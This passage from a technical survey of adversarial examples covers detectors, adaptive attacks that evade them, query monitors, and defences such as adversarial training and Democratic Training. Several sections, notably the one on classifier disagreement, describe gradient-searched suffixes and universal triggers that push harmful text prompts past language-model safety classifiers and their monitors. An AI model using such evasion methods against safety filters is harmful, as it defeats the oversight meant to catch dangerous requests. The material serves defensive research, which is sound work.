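One experiment gives good reason to doubt that ignoring the input automatically improves transfer. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) made perturbations on CLIP from the original image, from random noise and from the average image of a dataset, then added each one to the original. On models built differently from CLIP, perturbations made from noise or the average image lost more of their effect than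 those made from the original image, and their gradients agreed less with the new models' gradients. The image's content apparently helped the search find weaknesses that the models shared. However, perturbations made from noise aren't the same as universal ones optimized over many photographs.

For image perturbations, transfer seems to depend more on the attack method than on whether the same pattern is used on every image. The fixed ResNet-152 pattern from 2016 changed 47.0% of VGG-16's labels, while plain I-FGSM from ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 on 36.5% of images with a larger budget. This is weak evidence for universal patterns because the tests differed, and OPS reached 98.8% on VGG-16. Averaging over many photographs can remove details that matter only on one image, but the resulting pattern can still depend on details of the surrogate.

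There is more reason to expect better transfer when the signal relies on something the attacker knows many models have learned, such as the meaning of a written name or a word's association with a label in a shared dataset. The attack then doesn't depend on two models having similar gradients. Procedural noise may have a similar advantage on convolutional networks, since the Perlin pattern that worked best on Inception v3 caused even more errors on VGG-19 and ResNet-50.

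## Detecting each kind of attack

An attack that fools a classifier can still fail if a person notices that the input looks odd or a program called a detector flags it. Some attacks leave a pattern that appears only when a defender examines many inputs together.

People usually miss small perturbations but can easily see added words and labels. This helps only if someone looks at the inputs, and people often use classifiers because they have too many inputs to look at. A program could flag every photograph that contains writing, but by the estimate cited earlier, half the images in one large web collection contain some, so most of the flagged photographs would probably not be attacks.

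### Two ways to check a single input

A detector gives each input a score and flags it if the score passes a threshold. The threshold determines the false positive rate, the share of clean inputs that the detector flags. Researchers also report the AUC, the probability that a random attacked input scores higher than a random clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

One type of detector simplifies the input, for example by blurring it or reducing the number of colours, and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes. Suppose two neighbouring pixels both have the value 100, and a perturbation changes them to 108 and 92. Averaging the two restores 100, while large shapes in the photograph remain. Attacked inputs should be more sensitive to such changes because, as Ji, Zhang and Wang (2018) point out in *EagleEye*, an attacker who looks for the smallest perturbation produces an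 input unusually close to the decision boundary. A slight change can then move the input back across it.

In the AlexNet test described earlier, shrinking and enlarging the images stopped about two thirds of DeepFool's perturbations, but making the perturbations three times as long restored most of their success. These longer perturbations were still only about 0.6% as long as the image, which weakens Ji and colleagues' argument that a larger perturbation puts the attacker in a dilemma because people can see it more easily.

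*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes a detector that measures how well an image matches a fixed set of general captions, changes the image slightly, and measures again. It combines the average shift with other statistics about the matches.

The second type of detector examines the network's hidden activations, the numbers that its internal layers compute. If a perturbation causes the network to label a picture of a dog "cat", the picture's activations may still differ from those of real cat pictures. *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection* (2024) describes earlier detectors that fit a probability distribution to the activations of clean images and flag any image whose activations are too improbable under that distribution.

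A simple detector measures how many standard deviations each activation lies from its average for the predicted class, then squares and adds the results. Suppose images of real cats average 5 on one unit and 2 on another, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. A perturbed dog image that the classifier labels "cat" has activations of 5.5 and 4, so it scores 0.5² + 4² = 16.25. If the two activations are independent and normally distributed, only 5% of real cat images score above 6, so the detector flags the dog image.

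### Attackers who know about the detector

An attacker who knows about such a detector can optimize a perturbation to change the label and also keep the detector's score low. This is called an adaptive attack.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers and defeated all of them. Even when the attacker didn't know about the detector, six of the ten were much less effective than their designers had believed. When the attacker had full knowledge, five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

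One of the ten was a separate network trained to distinguish clean images from attacked ones. It detected 98% of ordinary attacks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. To defeat it, Carlini and Wagner combined the classifier and the detector into a single classifier with an extra class, "adversarial", whose score is

(D(x) + 1) × the highest score of any ordinary class.

D(x) is positive when the detector flags the input. If the highest ordinary score is 10 and D(x) = 0.2, the extra class scores 12, so the combined classifier picks it. If D(x) = −0.2, the extra class scores 8, so the combined classifier picks an ordinary label. Any input that receives an ordinary label has therefore passed the detector, so the attacker can run the usual targeted attack on the combined classifier.

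This attack succeeded every time, with an average perturbation length of 2.31, compared with 2.05 for an undefended classifier. A similar defence, which retrained the classifier itself with an "adversarial" class, increased the length only to 2.26. On CIFAR-10 the increase was less than 5%, and the attacked images looked the same as the originals. The detectors had learned to recognize the output of particular attacks, and a small additional change could disguise that output.

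Later detectors resisted this approach for a while, partly because attackers often optimized a weighted sum of the two objectives. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explain that such a search can waste its norm budget by pushing the detector's score far below the threshold while the classifier still gives the correct label. The selective version of their attack targets the classifier until the label changes, and targets the detector only while the label stays wrong. The orthogonal version also removes the part of each step that would affect the other objective.

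For example, suppose the best direction for fooling the classifier is (1, 0) and the best direction for lowering the detector's score is (−0.6, 0.8). A step along the first direction partly undoes progress along the second. Subtracting the part of the first direction that lies along the second leaves (0.64, 0.48), which is perpendicular to the second. This step keeps 64% of the progress against the classifier and, to a first approximation, leaves the detector's score unchanged.

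Bryniarski and colleagues attacked four detectors that nobody had yet broken. The table shows how often the attacked image received the chosen label without being flagged, for the better version of the attack in each case. Budgets are fractions of the pixel range.

| What the detector checks | Best attack in the original paper | New attack, budget 0.01, 5% false positives | New attack, budget 8/255, 5% false positives | New attack, budget 8/255, 50% false positives |
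|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to planted decoys | 2% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Hidden activations | At most 13% | 83% | 100% | 87% |
| Agreement with a second model that transforms the image first | At most 9% | 93% | 100% | 98% |
| Relations between neighbouring pixels | 3% | 99% | 100% | 62% |

The last column is striking because a detector that rejects half of all clean images is useless in practice. The detectors in the second and third rows are modern versions of the two types described above, and both failed almost completely at the usual budget.

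### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a general reason to doubt that better detector design would fix these failures. Suppose a classifier with a detector either gives the correct label or rejects the input for every perturbation of length up to ε. Tramèr proves that one can build from it a classifier that never rejects an input and gives the correct label for every perturbation of length up to ε/2.

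If the detector accepts the attacked input, the new classifier returns the label as usual. If not, it searches within a distance of ε/2 for an input that the detector accepts, and returns that input's label. At least one such input exists, because the clean original is no more than ε/2 away. Any input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and within that distance the detector accepts only inputs with the correct label.

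This search is far too slow to run on a real network, so the proof doesn't produce a practical classifier. Tramèr uses it to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. If a detector handles 90% of CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 8/255, some classifier must be 90% accurate under attack at 4/255. The best classifier known at the time reached about 79% without extra data. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known one.

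A slow classifier of this kind could conceivably exist, so this doesn't prove that the 12 claims were false. However, the construction needs no more training data than the detector did, and researchers had found no way to gain robustness just by spending more computation on each input. The theorem also concerns the worst perturbation for every input. It rules out only a detector that stops everything the attacker could do within the budget, so a reliable detector for one particular universal perturbation remains possible.

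More recent detectors still do poorly when their designers test them against adaptive attacks. The detector in *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers. At a 5% false positive rate, the detector alone gave a robust accuracy of only 20.72% to 23.39% against an attacker with full access to both the detector and the classifier.

*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, November 2026) describes a detector that does better. It uses a verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier and is trained to correctly label images that fool the original and are also difficult for the verifier. The detector flags an input if the verifier gives a low probability to the original classifier's answer.

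They attacked this detector and four older ones on three image datasets, tailoring the attack to each detector. With a budget of 8/255 per pixel, between 51% and 58% of successful attacks got past this detector, compared with 97% to 100% for the older ones. The older detectors' AUCs were mostly below 10%, which means they usually rated attacked images as less suspicious than clean ones.

The verifier is an improvement, but it still catches only 39% to 47% of these attacks at a 5% false-positive rate. If 100 of 10,000 images were attacks, it would catch fewer than 50 and also flag about 500 clean images. It was not trained on attacks that limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and it missed about 95% of them on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, but only 38% on a third dataset.

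Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tested which parts of the design mattered. Without training on attacked images, the detector missed 99.8% of attacks on CIFAR-10. Using hidden activations to choose harder training images slightly worsened detection but improved the verifier's accuracy on clean images. These results fit Tramèr's argument, since the useful part of the detector is a second classifier that has become more robust.

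### Entropy in the deep layers

Universal perturbations have a more specific weakness. Their features can dominate those of the photograph, and *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* found that this shows up in the entropy of a network's layers. Entropy measures how evenly activity is spread over a layer's units. The researchers first rescaled the activations into positive numbers p₁, p₂, … that sum to one, then computed

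H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ.

With natural logarithms, four equally active units give an entropy of 1.39. If one unit has 97% of the activity and the other three have 1% each, the entropy is 0.17.

They ran the same photographs through a network with and without a targeted universal perturbation. In the shallow layers, the entropies were similar. In the middle layers, some attacked images had lower entropy, but no clear line divided the two groups. In the deep layers, the attacked images had abnormally low entropy, which clearly separated them from the clean photographs. The perturbation by itself also produced low entropy there, and the entropy of the attacked images followed that of the perturbation more closely than that of the clean photographs. The published graphs are for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and the researchers report similar results for six other networks.

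The perturbations in this experiment came from a standard attack that was not designed to keep the entropy normal. The separation is therefore little evidence that detection would work against an adaptive attacker, who could add a loss term that rewards high entropy in the deep layers. The history of activation-based detectors is a reason to expect this to work at least partly. However, the attacker would need a single pattern that both fools the classifier and keeps the entropy high on most images, which is a stricter requirement than finding a different perturbation for each image.

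In *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations*, Ning, Dai and colleagues (2024) noticed that universal perturbations visibly change attribution maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the classifier's answer. A defender could use this change to detect the attack, but the researchers then designed universal perturbations that mislead both the classifier and the attribution method.

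### Counting labels in a stream

A defender who sees many inputs can look for an attack that is hard to recognize in any one of them. Suppose 10,000 inputs are spread evenly over 1,000 classes. An accurate classifier predicts each label about 10 times, typically varying by about 3. If 5% of the inputs, or 500, carry a targeted universal perturbation that succeeds 70% of the time, the target label gains about 350 predictions, which makes it about 36 times as common as usual.

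If the same 500 inputs instead had input-specific perturbations that caused scattered errors, each label would gain and lose about half a prediction on average, so no label would stand out.

Even a much smaller universal attack could be noticeable. An alarm that goes off when any label reaches 25 predictions would go off falsely in roughly 5% of clean batches. About 21 attacked inputs, or 0.2% of the stream, would bring a label's expected count to 25.

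The peak comes from the shared target label, not the shared pattern. Input-specific perturbations that all target one label would cause the same peak, and an untargeted universal perturbation with several dominant labels would cause several lower peaks. An attacker can also avoid a peak by sending fewer attacked inputs at a time or by using patterns with different targets. With 100 patterns, each targeting a different label, each label would gain about 3.5 predictions, which is close to ordinary random variation.

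Real streams are harder to monitor than this example because the mix of classes changes. A news event can make one kind of photograph suddenly common. With ten classes instead of 1,000, the normal count would be 1,000 and the attack would raise it by about 35%. An ordinary change in what people upload could cause the same increase.

After an alarm, the defender may be able to recover the pattern by averaging the images that received the suspicious label. If pixel values typically vary by 60 units between photographs, averaging 360 photographs reduces this variation to about 3 units. A pattern that changes each pixel by 10 units would then stand out against an average of ordinary photographs. The defender could check later images for that pattern. The attacker could then switch patterns, since many different ones can work on the same network.

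Another option is to monitor the classifier's scores instead of its labels. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, studied classifiers that judge whether a text prompt is harmful. One monitor compared the distribution of the latest 100 scores with a reference distribution. In a simulation with a steady stream of unusual prompts, those prompts had to make up at least 20% of the traffic for the monitor to detect them at least 80% of the time. CUSUM, a method that accumulates small deviations over time, could detect a share of 4%, but only after about 930 prompts.

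This simulation based its unusual scores on paraphrased harmful prompts, so the figures are only a rough guide to deliberate attacks. A successful attack may be harder to detect, because it gives harmful prompts the same low scores as ordinary traffic. When Leong streamed 22 prompts that had fooled one classifier, that classifier's own monitor missed them in 38 of 40 tests. Mixed but harmless traffic raised the false alarm rate from 4.3% to 23.4% until Leong recalibrated the monitor.

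A defender can also apply a statistical test to a whole set of inputs, as *USAD* (2026) does. Its evaluation includes an adaptive attacker who perturbs all the images in the set together, raising the classifier's loss while keeping the test statistic low.

### Repeated queries

An attacker who learns about a model by querying it leaves evidence in the series of queries. HopSkipJump, for example, sends thousands of slightly different versions of one image. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed detecting this process instead of the finished image. Their monitor stores past queries and flags new ones that are too similar to them. They also introduced "query blinding", a class of attacks designed to get around such monitors.

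*Blacklight* (2020) reported that a monitor using this approach detected all five query attacks it faced, on every model tested. When the monitor rejected the queries it flagged, no attack finished within 100,000 queries.

Those attacks did not adapt to the monitor. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) introduced OARS, a method that first sends queries to find out how similar two images must be before the monitor reacts. It then adjusts its step size and redraws rejected queries to make progress without sending images that are too similar. Adding OARS to six standard attacks made them far more successful against four monitors, including Blacklight. In later tests reported in *AdvQDet* (2024), the adapted attacks succeeded 37% to 100% of the time against Blacklight and another monitor, PIHA.

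AdvQDet's monitor compares images using a specially tuned version of CLIP. It detected all six adapted attacks within an average of three queries and reduced their success to zero. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that OARS could beat the paper's monitor only by adding a lot of noise. Newer monitors can therefore counter OARS, but OARS was published before them, so it can't have been designed around their particular weaknesses. Monitors also have to avoid flagging innocent repetition, such as nearly identical frames from a fixed security camera.

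An attacker who prepares a universal perturbation on a surrogate model avoids query monitoring. The target model receives each altered photograph once, and the photographs differ from one another as much as ordinary ones do, so a monitor that looks for near-duplicates finds none. Written labels and trigger words chosen from a dataset's statistics also need no preparatory queries.

Whether an attack leaves a trail of queries depends on whether the attacker prepares it on the target or elsewhere. An input-specific perturbation made on a surrogate, like a fixed signal, needs just one submission. But the label-only methods described earlier for making universal perturbations query the target millions of times, often with the same images and slightly different patterns, so a monitor could notice the preparation.

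### Fluency filters and decoys for triggers

Nonsense triggers are easy to spot automatically, as *Universal Adversarial Triggers* points out. A fluency filter can use a language model to compute a text's perplexity and reject the text if its perplexity is too high. A phrase has a perplexity of 10,000 if the model gives each word a probability of 1 in 10,000, and a perplexity of 100 if each probability is 1 in 100.

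A perplexity filter needs to check short stretches of text, because a strange phrase may barely raise the perplexity of a long text. For example, adding three words with probabilities of 1 in 10,000 to 97 words with probabilities of 1 in 100 raises the perplexity only from 100 to about 115.

An attacker can use the same measure when searching for a trigger. The search described earlier used it to find "irredeemably disgusting garbage", which is fluent enough that a perplexity filter would have difficulty separating it from an ordinary insult. Single words such as "no" and "nobody" are even harder to filter because they are common and can begin a normal sentence.

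A defender can also plant decoys by training the classifier to respond strongly to a secret signal. An attacker's gradient search should then find this signal first, and the defender can recognize it. In the image version that Bryniarski and colleagues attacked, the decoys were sets of small squares. The detector compared an input's hidden activations with the average activations that each decoy caused, and flagged the input if they were too similar. It had an AUC of 99.4% against FGSM, but Bryniarski and colleagues' new attack found perturbations that avoided the decoys.

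For text, the decoys would be planted trigger words. The failure of the image version is a reason to doubt that they would work, but not direct evidence, because a search over words has fewer options than a search over pixels. Decoys also can catch only attackers who search the model. Someone who picks "no" from word counts never runs that search, so the decoys can't mislead them.

### Disagreement between classifiers

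A second classifier can reveal an attack that works only on the first. Leong tested this on text by attacking a version of the language model DeBERTa trained to recognize harmful prompts. The attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), used gradients to search for a suffix of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). It moved the scores of 47 out of 100 prompts into the safe range. Two more prompts scored in the safe range both before and after the attack.

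Leong then compared DeBERTa's scores with those of Llama Guard, another safety classifier, and raised an alarm if the gap was larger than on 95% of clean inputs. The alarm flagged 37 of the 49 prompts (75.5%), but only 6 of 49 (12.2%) when random suffixes of the same length replaced the optimized ones. It was therefore responding to the optimization and not just to strange text at the end of a prompt. Replacing Llama Guard with a different classifier raised the detection rate to 93.9%, and using both comparisons raised it to 98.0%, although a second comparison also adds false alarms.

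Each of these suffixes was specific to one prompt, unlike the triggers of Wallace and colleagues. The detector relies on the attack failing to transfer, and these suffixes transferred very badly. In another test, Leong gave Llama Guard 50 suffixes that had fooled DeBERTa, and none changed its classification.

An attacker with access to both classifiers can optimize against both. Leong tried this with two closely related versions of DeBERTa. Of 13 prompts that both originally classified as harmful, the attack got 6 past both. An attack with the correct gradients may succeed more often, because this one used an incorrect gradient for the second model. Leong also tested an attack that penalized disagreement between the classifiers. It failed on 14 of 20 prompts with one pair of classifiers but only 3 of 10 with another, so the first pair's resistance doesn't appear to be general.

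Universal triggers that exploit an association in shared training data could be much harder to detect by comparing classifiers. Wallace and colleagues found that adding the trigger "Nobody" reduced accuracy on entailment pairs to below 1%, even on a model they had not used to search for triggers. Two such models would usually give the same wrong answer, so comparing them would usually miss the attack. The second classifier would need to be trained on data without that association. Similarly, two versions of CLIP may both label an apple as an iPod because of the note attached to it, while an image classifier that has not learned to recognize text would be more likely to disagree.

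## Defending against each kind of attack

Training a classifier to resist perturbations computed for single inputs also protects it against universal perturbations of the same size. The reverse isn't true, and neither defence protects against attacks that add a word or a written label to the input.

### Why protection runs in one direction

Let error(x) be 1 when the classifier labels x wrongly and 0 when it labels x correctly, and let E stand for the average over inputs. An attacker who treats each input separately can choose any perturbation δ within the norm budget ε. A universal perturbation v within the same budget is one of those choices, so for every input

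error(x + v) ≤ max_δ error(x + δ).

Averaging over the inputs preserves the inequality. It holds for every v within the budget, so it also holds for the most damaging one:

max_v E[error(x + v)] ≤ E[max_δ error(x + δ)].

If a classifier labels 60% of inputs correctly even when each input receives its own worst-case perturbation within a given budget, no universal perturbation within that budget can bring its accuracy below 60%. This holds even for universal perturbations the defender doesn't know about.

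The two-coordinate linear classifier from the start shows why the reverse fails. The inputs (1, −0.5) and (−1, 0.5) lie on opposite sides of its boundary, each 0.2 away. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 can flip both by perturbing each one separately, but a single fixed vector moves both scores in the same direction and flips at most one. The classifier's accuracy on these two inputs is therefore 50% under the worst universal perturbation and 0% under input-specific ones.

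The guarantee applies only to the same inputs, norm and budget. A classifier that resists changes of 8 units per pixel may still fail against a pattern that changes pixels by 10. The inequality also holds only for the true worst case, which researchers usually estimate by running an attack such as PGD. If the attack misses some damaging perturbations, the classifier looks more robust than it is, and a good universal attack could do more damage than estimated.

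Visible cues fall outside the perturbation budget, so to resist them a defender has to change how much weight the classifier gives them.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts the attacker's problem inside the training objective:

min_θ E[max_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y)], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The inner maximization searches for the most damaging perturbation of each training image, and the outer minimization adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce the damage. Mądry and colleagues used PGD for the inner problem. For every batch, the defender attacks the current network and then trains it on the attacked images with their correct labels.

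Adversarial training with ten steps of PGD takes about eleven times as much computation per update as ordinary training. Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass per batch, and each PGD step adds one more of each.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images, because some of the features that a small perturbation can reverse are useful for classification. Suppose a network can rely on a faint texture that gives the right answer on 95% of images, or on a shape that gives the right answer on 85%. A small perturbation can reverse the texture but can't change the shape. Ordinary training favours the texture, while adversarial training favours the shape, which raises accuracy under attack from 0% to 85% but lowers accuracy on clean images by 10 points.

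A variant called TRADES lets the defender adjust this trade-off. It minimizes

L(f_θ(x), y) + β max_δ D(f_θ(x), f_θ(x + δ)),

where D measures how much the perturbation changes the network's confidence in each class. A larger β makes the network more stable at the expense of its accuracy on clean images. In tests in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, TRADES reduced the targeted success rate of universal perturbations to 2.2% but also lowered clean accuracy by 11.0 points.

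Resisting input-specific perturbations is even harder. In Tramèr's 2021 comparison, the best known accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 without extra training data was about 79%, with a perturbation budget of only 4/255.

### Certificates

Adversarial training can make every known attack fail without proving that no other attack would succeed. Randomised smoothing gives a proof, though only for small perturbations. The defender classifies many copies of an input, each with different random Gaussian noise, and returns the most common label. If that label has a probability p above one half, no perturbation shorter than

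R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies.

The formula comes from the worst case, a flat boundary. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on one side, the input must be 1.28σ from the boundary, because 90% of a normal distribution lies below 1.28 standard deviations. An attacker has to move the input that far before half of the copies cross. If the region containing 90% of the copies has any other shape, the attacker has to move the input at least as far. The defender estimates p from a large sample of copies and uses a cautious lower bound. Classifying one image can therefore take thousands of passes through the network.

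With pixel values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified length is 0.64, or 163 on the scale from 0 to 255. DeepFool's perturbations for CaffeNet were typically about 135 long, so this certificate would cover a perturbation of that size, but not the first universal perturbations, which had a length of 2,000. Certifying that length at the same p would require noise with a standard deviation about six times the full pixel range, which would make the picture unrecognizable. Without a certificate, this method can't rule out an attack, but there may not be one.

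By the inequality above, certificates for single inputs also provide a guarantee against universal perturbations. If 60% of test images are correctly classified and certified for length ε, a universal perturbation within ε leaves at least 60% of them correct. A certificate designed for universal perturbations can guarantee more because it takes into account that every input receives the same v. In the linear example, neither input has an individual certificate for length 0.5, so individual certificates guarantee nothing. Analyzing both inputs together proves that at least one keeps its label, which guarantees 50%. This guarantee covers only the inputs analyzed, and extending it to new ones requires a further statistical argument.

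### Retraining on known patterns

*Universal Adversarial Perturbations* reported a more direct defence in 2016. The researchers computed ten universal perturbations for VGG-F and trained the network for five more passes through the data. Each training image had a 50% chance of receiving one of the ten, scaled to the smallest size that fooled the network on that image. A new universal perturbation computed for the retrained network changed 76.2% of the labels, compared with 93.7% before retraining.

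The researchers repeated the procedure with ten new perturbations computed for the retrained network, and the fooling rate was 80.0%. Further rounds never brought the rate below 76.2%. The first round had slightly increased the error rate on clean images.

The variety of universal perturbations helps explain this. Any two of the five patterns found for GoogLeNet had a cosine similarity of at most 0.1. Suppose training made a network completely insensitive to ten patterns at right angles to one another. A new pattern with a cosine similarity of 0.1 to each would lose 10 × 0.1², or 10%, of its squared length. It would keep about 95% of its length, so the attacker would lose very little by switching to it.

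Blocking a single trigger word fails for a similar reason. If a defender removes "nobody" from every sentence pair, an attacker can use "no", "tv" or "naked" instead. Removing all the words associated with a label would damage many harmless sentences. An attacker who uses written labels can try the name of every class the model can predict.

### Training with a shared perturbation

A fixed pool of patterns goes out of date as the network changes. *Universal Adversarial Training* instead updates the perturbation during training, solving

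min_θ max_v E[L(f_θ(x + v), y)].

The only difference from ordinary adversarial training is that the maximum is taken over the average loss rather than over each image's loss, so all images share one v. This takes much less computation, because the defender can update v once per batch and a single backward pass can supply the gradients for both v and the parameters. The attack is also weaker, so the network can keep useful features that only an input-specific perturbation could reverse. For the same reason, resistance to v is little evidence of resistance to attacks on single inputs.

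Shared adversarial training lies between the two. It splits each batch into groups and computes one perturbation per group, so a batch of 64 images in groups of eight has eight perturbations. Groups of one give ordinary adversarial training. As the groups get larger, the worst possible loss can only stay the same or fall, by the argument that gave the inequality. The defender can therefore use the group size to choose how much protection against input-specific attacks to give up for better accuracy on clean images.

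### Democratic Training

The method in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* doesn't compute universal perturbations at all. It relies on the finding that they cause abnormally low entropy in a network's deep layers, where a few units dominate. The defender creates training images with the same symptom and teaches the network to classify them correctly:

1. Take a batch of clean images. The whole method needs at most 5% of the original training set.
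2. Perturb each image in small gradient steps that lower the entropy of the last pooling or dense layer, keeping the change within a norm budget.
3. Update the network to reduce αL(low-entropy images) + (1 − α)L(clean images), using the correct labels for both.
4. Repeat with new batches.

The second step doesn't involve a target class, so this method takes no more work for 1,000 classes than for ten. Defences that precompute a pattern for every possible target need 1,000 patterns for ImageNet. Repairing a network took between 7 and 36 minutes on one graphics card.

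The researchers attacked seven networks with targeted universal perturbations, using several target classes for each. They then repaired the networks and applied the same perturbations again.

| Network and data | Targeted success, before | Targeted success, after | Accuracy under attack, before | Accuracy under attack, after | Change in clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 71.4% | 0.2% | 13.4% | 61.7% | −2 |
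| VGG-19, ImageNet | 70.1% | 7.7% | 6.7% | 43.1% | −4 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 58.4% | 0.4% | 19.5% | 54.9% | −3 |
| MobileNet, sign-language letters | 99.7% | 0.4% | 3.5% | 89.4% | −2 |
| ShuffleNetV2, Caltech101 objects | 84.2% | 1.8% | 5.9% | 71.5% | −1 |
| ResNet-50, satellite images | 78.4% | 4.8% | 23.6% | 78.6% | −1 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 3.1% | 15.4% | 86.0% | −3 |
| Average | 79.4% | 2.8% | 12.6% | 69.3% | −2 |

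The average targeted success rate of 2.8% makes the repair look more complete than it is, because the patterns still caused many errors, though rarely the one the attacker wanted. The repaired networks were about 80% accurate on clean images and 69.3% on attacked ones, and VGG-19's accuracy fell by about 23 points.

The repair also worked against four other ways of making universal perturbations, including LaVAN, which confines its noise to 2% of the image. Their average success rates ranged from 49.7% to 79.0% before the repair and from 0.9% to 2.9% after it. The repair was less effective against perturbations larger than those used in training. When the researchers repaired ResNet-50 with a budget of 10/255, patterns of 15/255 still reached the target 11.5% of the time, down from 91.3%, and accuracy under that attack was only 36.4%.

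### Attacks on the repaired networks

Old patterns are an easy test because the attacker can compute new ones. When the researchers ran their main attack on six repaired networks with full access to the parameters, the new patterns produced the target label 23.6% of the time on average, ranging from 5.8% on GoogLeNet to 40.9% on ShuffleNetV2. Average accuracy under attack was 48.6%. The repair therefore makes effective patterns considerably harder to find but doesn't remove them.

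In a second test, the researchers added a term to the attack that kept the entropy of the attacked images from falling. Patterns made this way had a success rate of at most 0.1% on the repaired ResNet-50. But the researchers appear to have made the patterns on the original network, so the test doesn't cover an attacker who controls the entropy and has access to the repaired parameters.

The same test showed that an attacker can restore nearly normal average entropy with little loss of success, which is worrying for detectors based on entropy. At one setting, the attacked images had an average entropy of 7.07 on the original network, almost the same as the 7.1 for clean images. The patterns still produced the target label 75.9% of the time, compared with 76.4% for patterns made without regard to entropy.

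The experiments used only convolutional networks and universal attacks, so the results are no evidence of protection against input-specific perturbations. The researchers leave transformers and other types of attack to future work.

### Comparison with other defences

*Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* also reports average results for eight other defences. "Fine-tuning" here means brief extra training on the same small set of clean images.

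| Defence | Targeted success | Accuracy under attack | Change in clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial fine-tuning, untargeted | 45.5% | 29.5% | −16.8 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning, target class known | 16.7% | 46.4% | −10.4 |
| Fine-tuning on ten patterns, target class known | 22.3% | 47.6% | 0.0 |
| TRADES | 2.2% | 81.6% | −11.0 |
| Selective feature regeneration | 1.1% | 46.8% | −2.2 |
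| Clipping large feature vectors | 55.9% | 15.0% | −7.3 |
| Suppressing large feature vectors | 62.3% | 14.9% | −1.3 |
| DensePure | 1.0% | 80.2% | −12.1 |
| Democratic Training | 2.8% | 69.3% | −2 |

Selective feature regeneration adds layers that repair vulnerable internal features, but the defender has to compute 25 universal perturbations to train those layers. Visible adversarial patches tend to make the network's internal feature vectors very large. The clipping and suppressing methods limit the size of these vectors, but they did little against these universal perturbations. DensePure removes noise from several random versions of each image and takes a majority vote, which slows down every prediction.

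The poor results for adversarial fine-tuning are weak evidence against adversarial training in general, which normally uses the full training set and many more updates. By the inequality, a network that is 29.5% accurate under a universal attack is at most 29.5% accurate under the worst input-specific attack with the same budget. The fine-tuning evidently failed to make the networks robust to either kind of attack.

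The figures for TRADES and DensePure are also hard to compare with the rest. The paper describes the adversarial training results as averages over six networks. No six of the seven networks averaged more than 85% on clean images before the defence, so a loss of 11.0 points would leave at most 74%. An accuracy of 81.6% under attack would then be higher than the accuracy on clean images. The researchers probably tested these two defences on different networks, so their apparent lead over Democratic Training in accuracy under attack may not be real.

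### Removing shortcuts from the decision rule

To defend against misleading cues, the defender finds which ones the classifier relies on and reduces that reliance. Zheng and colleagues describe methods that use group labels, which record both the class of a training image and the cue it contains, such as "waterbird, water background". With these labels, the defender can rebalance the data. If 950 of 1,000 waterbirds are on water and 50 are on land, giving each land image 19 times the weight makes the two groups count equally. If the defender balances the land birds too, the background no longer predicts the class. For SNLI, the defender could similarly add entailment and neutral pairs containing "nobody" until the word no longer predicted contradiction.

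Group labels take a lot of work to produce, and people can label only the cues they have noticed. Zheng and colleagues' method, ShortcutProbe, looks for images from different classes that receive the same prediction. It then searches for a small set of directions in the network's internal representation that is enough to produce that prediction. If pictures of landbirds and waterbirds both get the label "waterbird", these directions may represent the water.

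ShortcutProbe then retrains only the last layer to minimize

λ × loss on the full representation / loss on the shortcut alone.

The ratio falls when the network classifies the images correctly and when the shortcut by itself leads to wrong answers. The earlier layers still detect the water, but the last layer learns to give it less weight.

Some repairs need no retraining. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) break a network's internal activations into "concepts", each corresponding to a recurring kind of image patch. For each of the network's mistakes, they compute the gradient step on the activations that would move the answer towards the correct label, and check which concepts the step adds or removes.

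Suppose the network misses a waterbird because the bird is standing on land. The picture already contains the bird but no water, so the correcting step tends to add the concept for water. When the network mistakes a landbird for a waterbird because of the sea behind it, the step tends to remove that concept. A concept's score is the average of the net rate at which the step adds it in the first kind of mistake and the net rate at which the step removes it in the second. A concept that the step adds in 70% of missed waterbirds and removes in 60% of false ones scores 0.65. Vitry and colleagues treat any concept that scores above 0.55 as a likely shortcut.

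Suppressing the highest-ranked concepts improved worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever combination of class and cue the network handles worst. The gain was up to 17.9 points on Waterbirds, a set of bird images with land and water backgrounds, and up to 10.4 points on CelebA, where the task was to recognize blond hair and gender was the misleading cue. The concepts found on CelebA matched gender only loosely, so the method can improve a classifier without cleanly isolating the known cue. It also relies on the classifier's mistakes on a labelled set of images, so it will miss any cue that causes no mistakes there.

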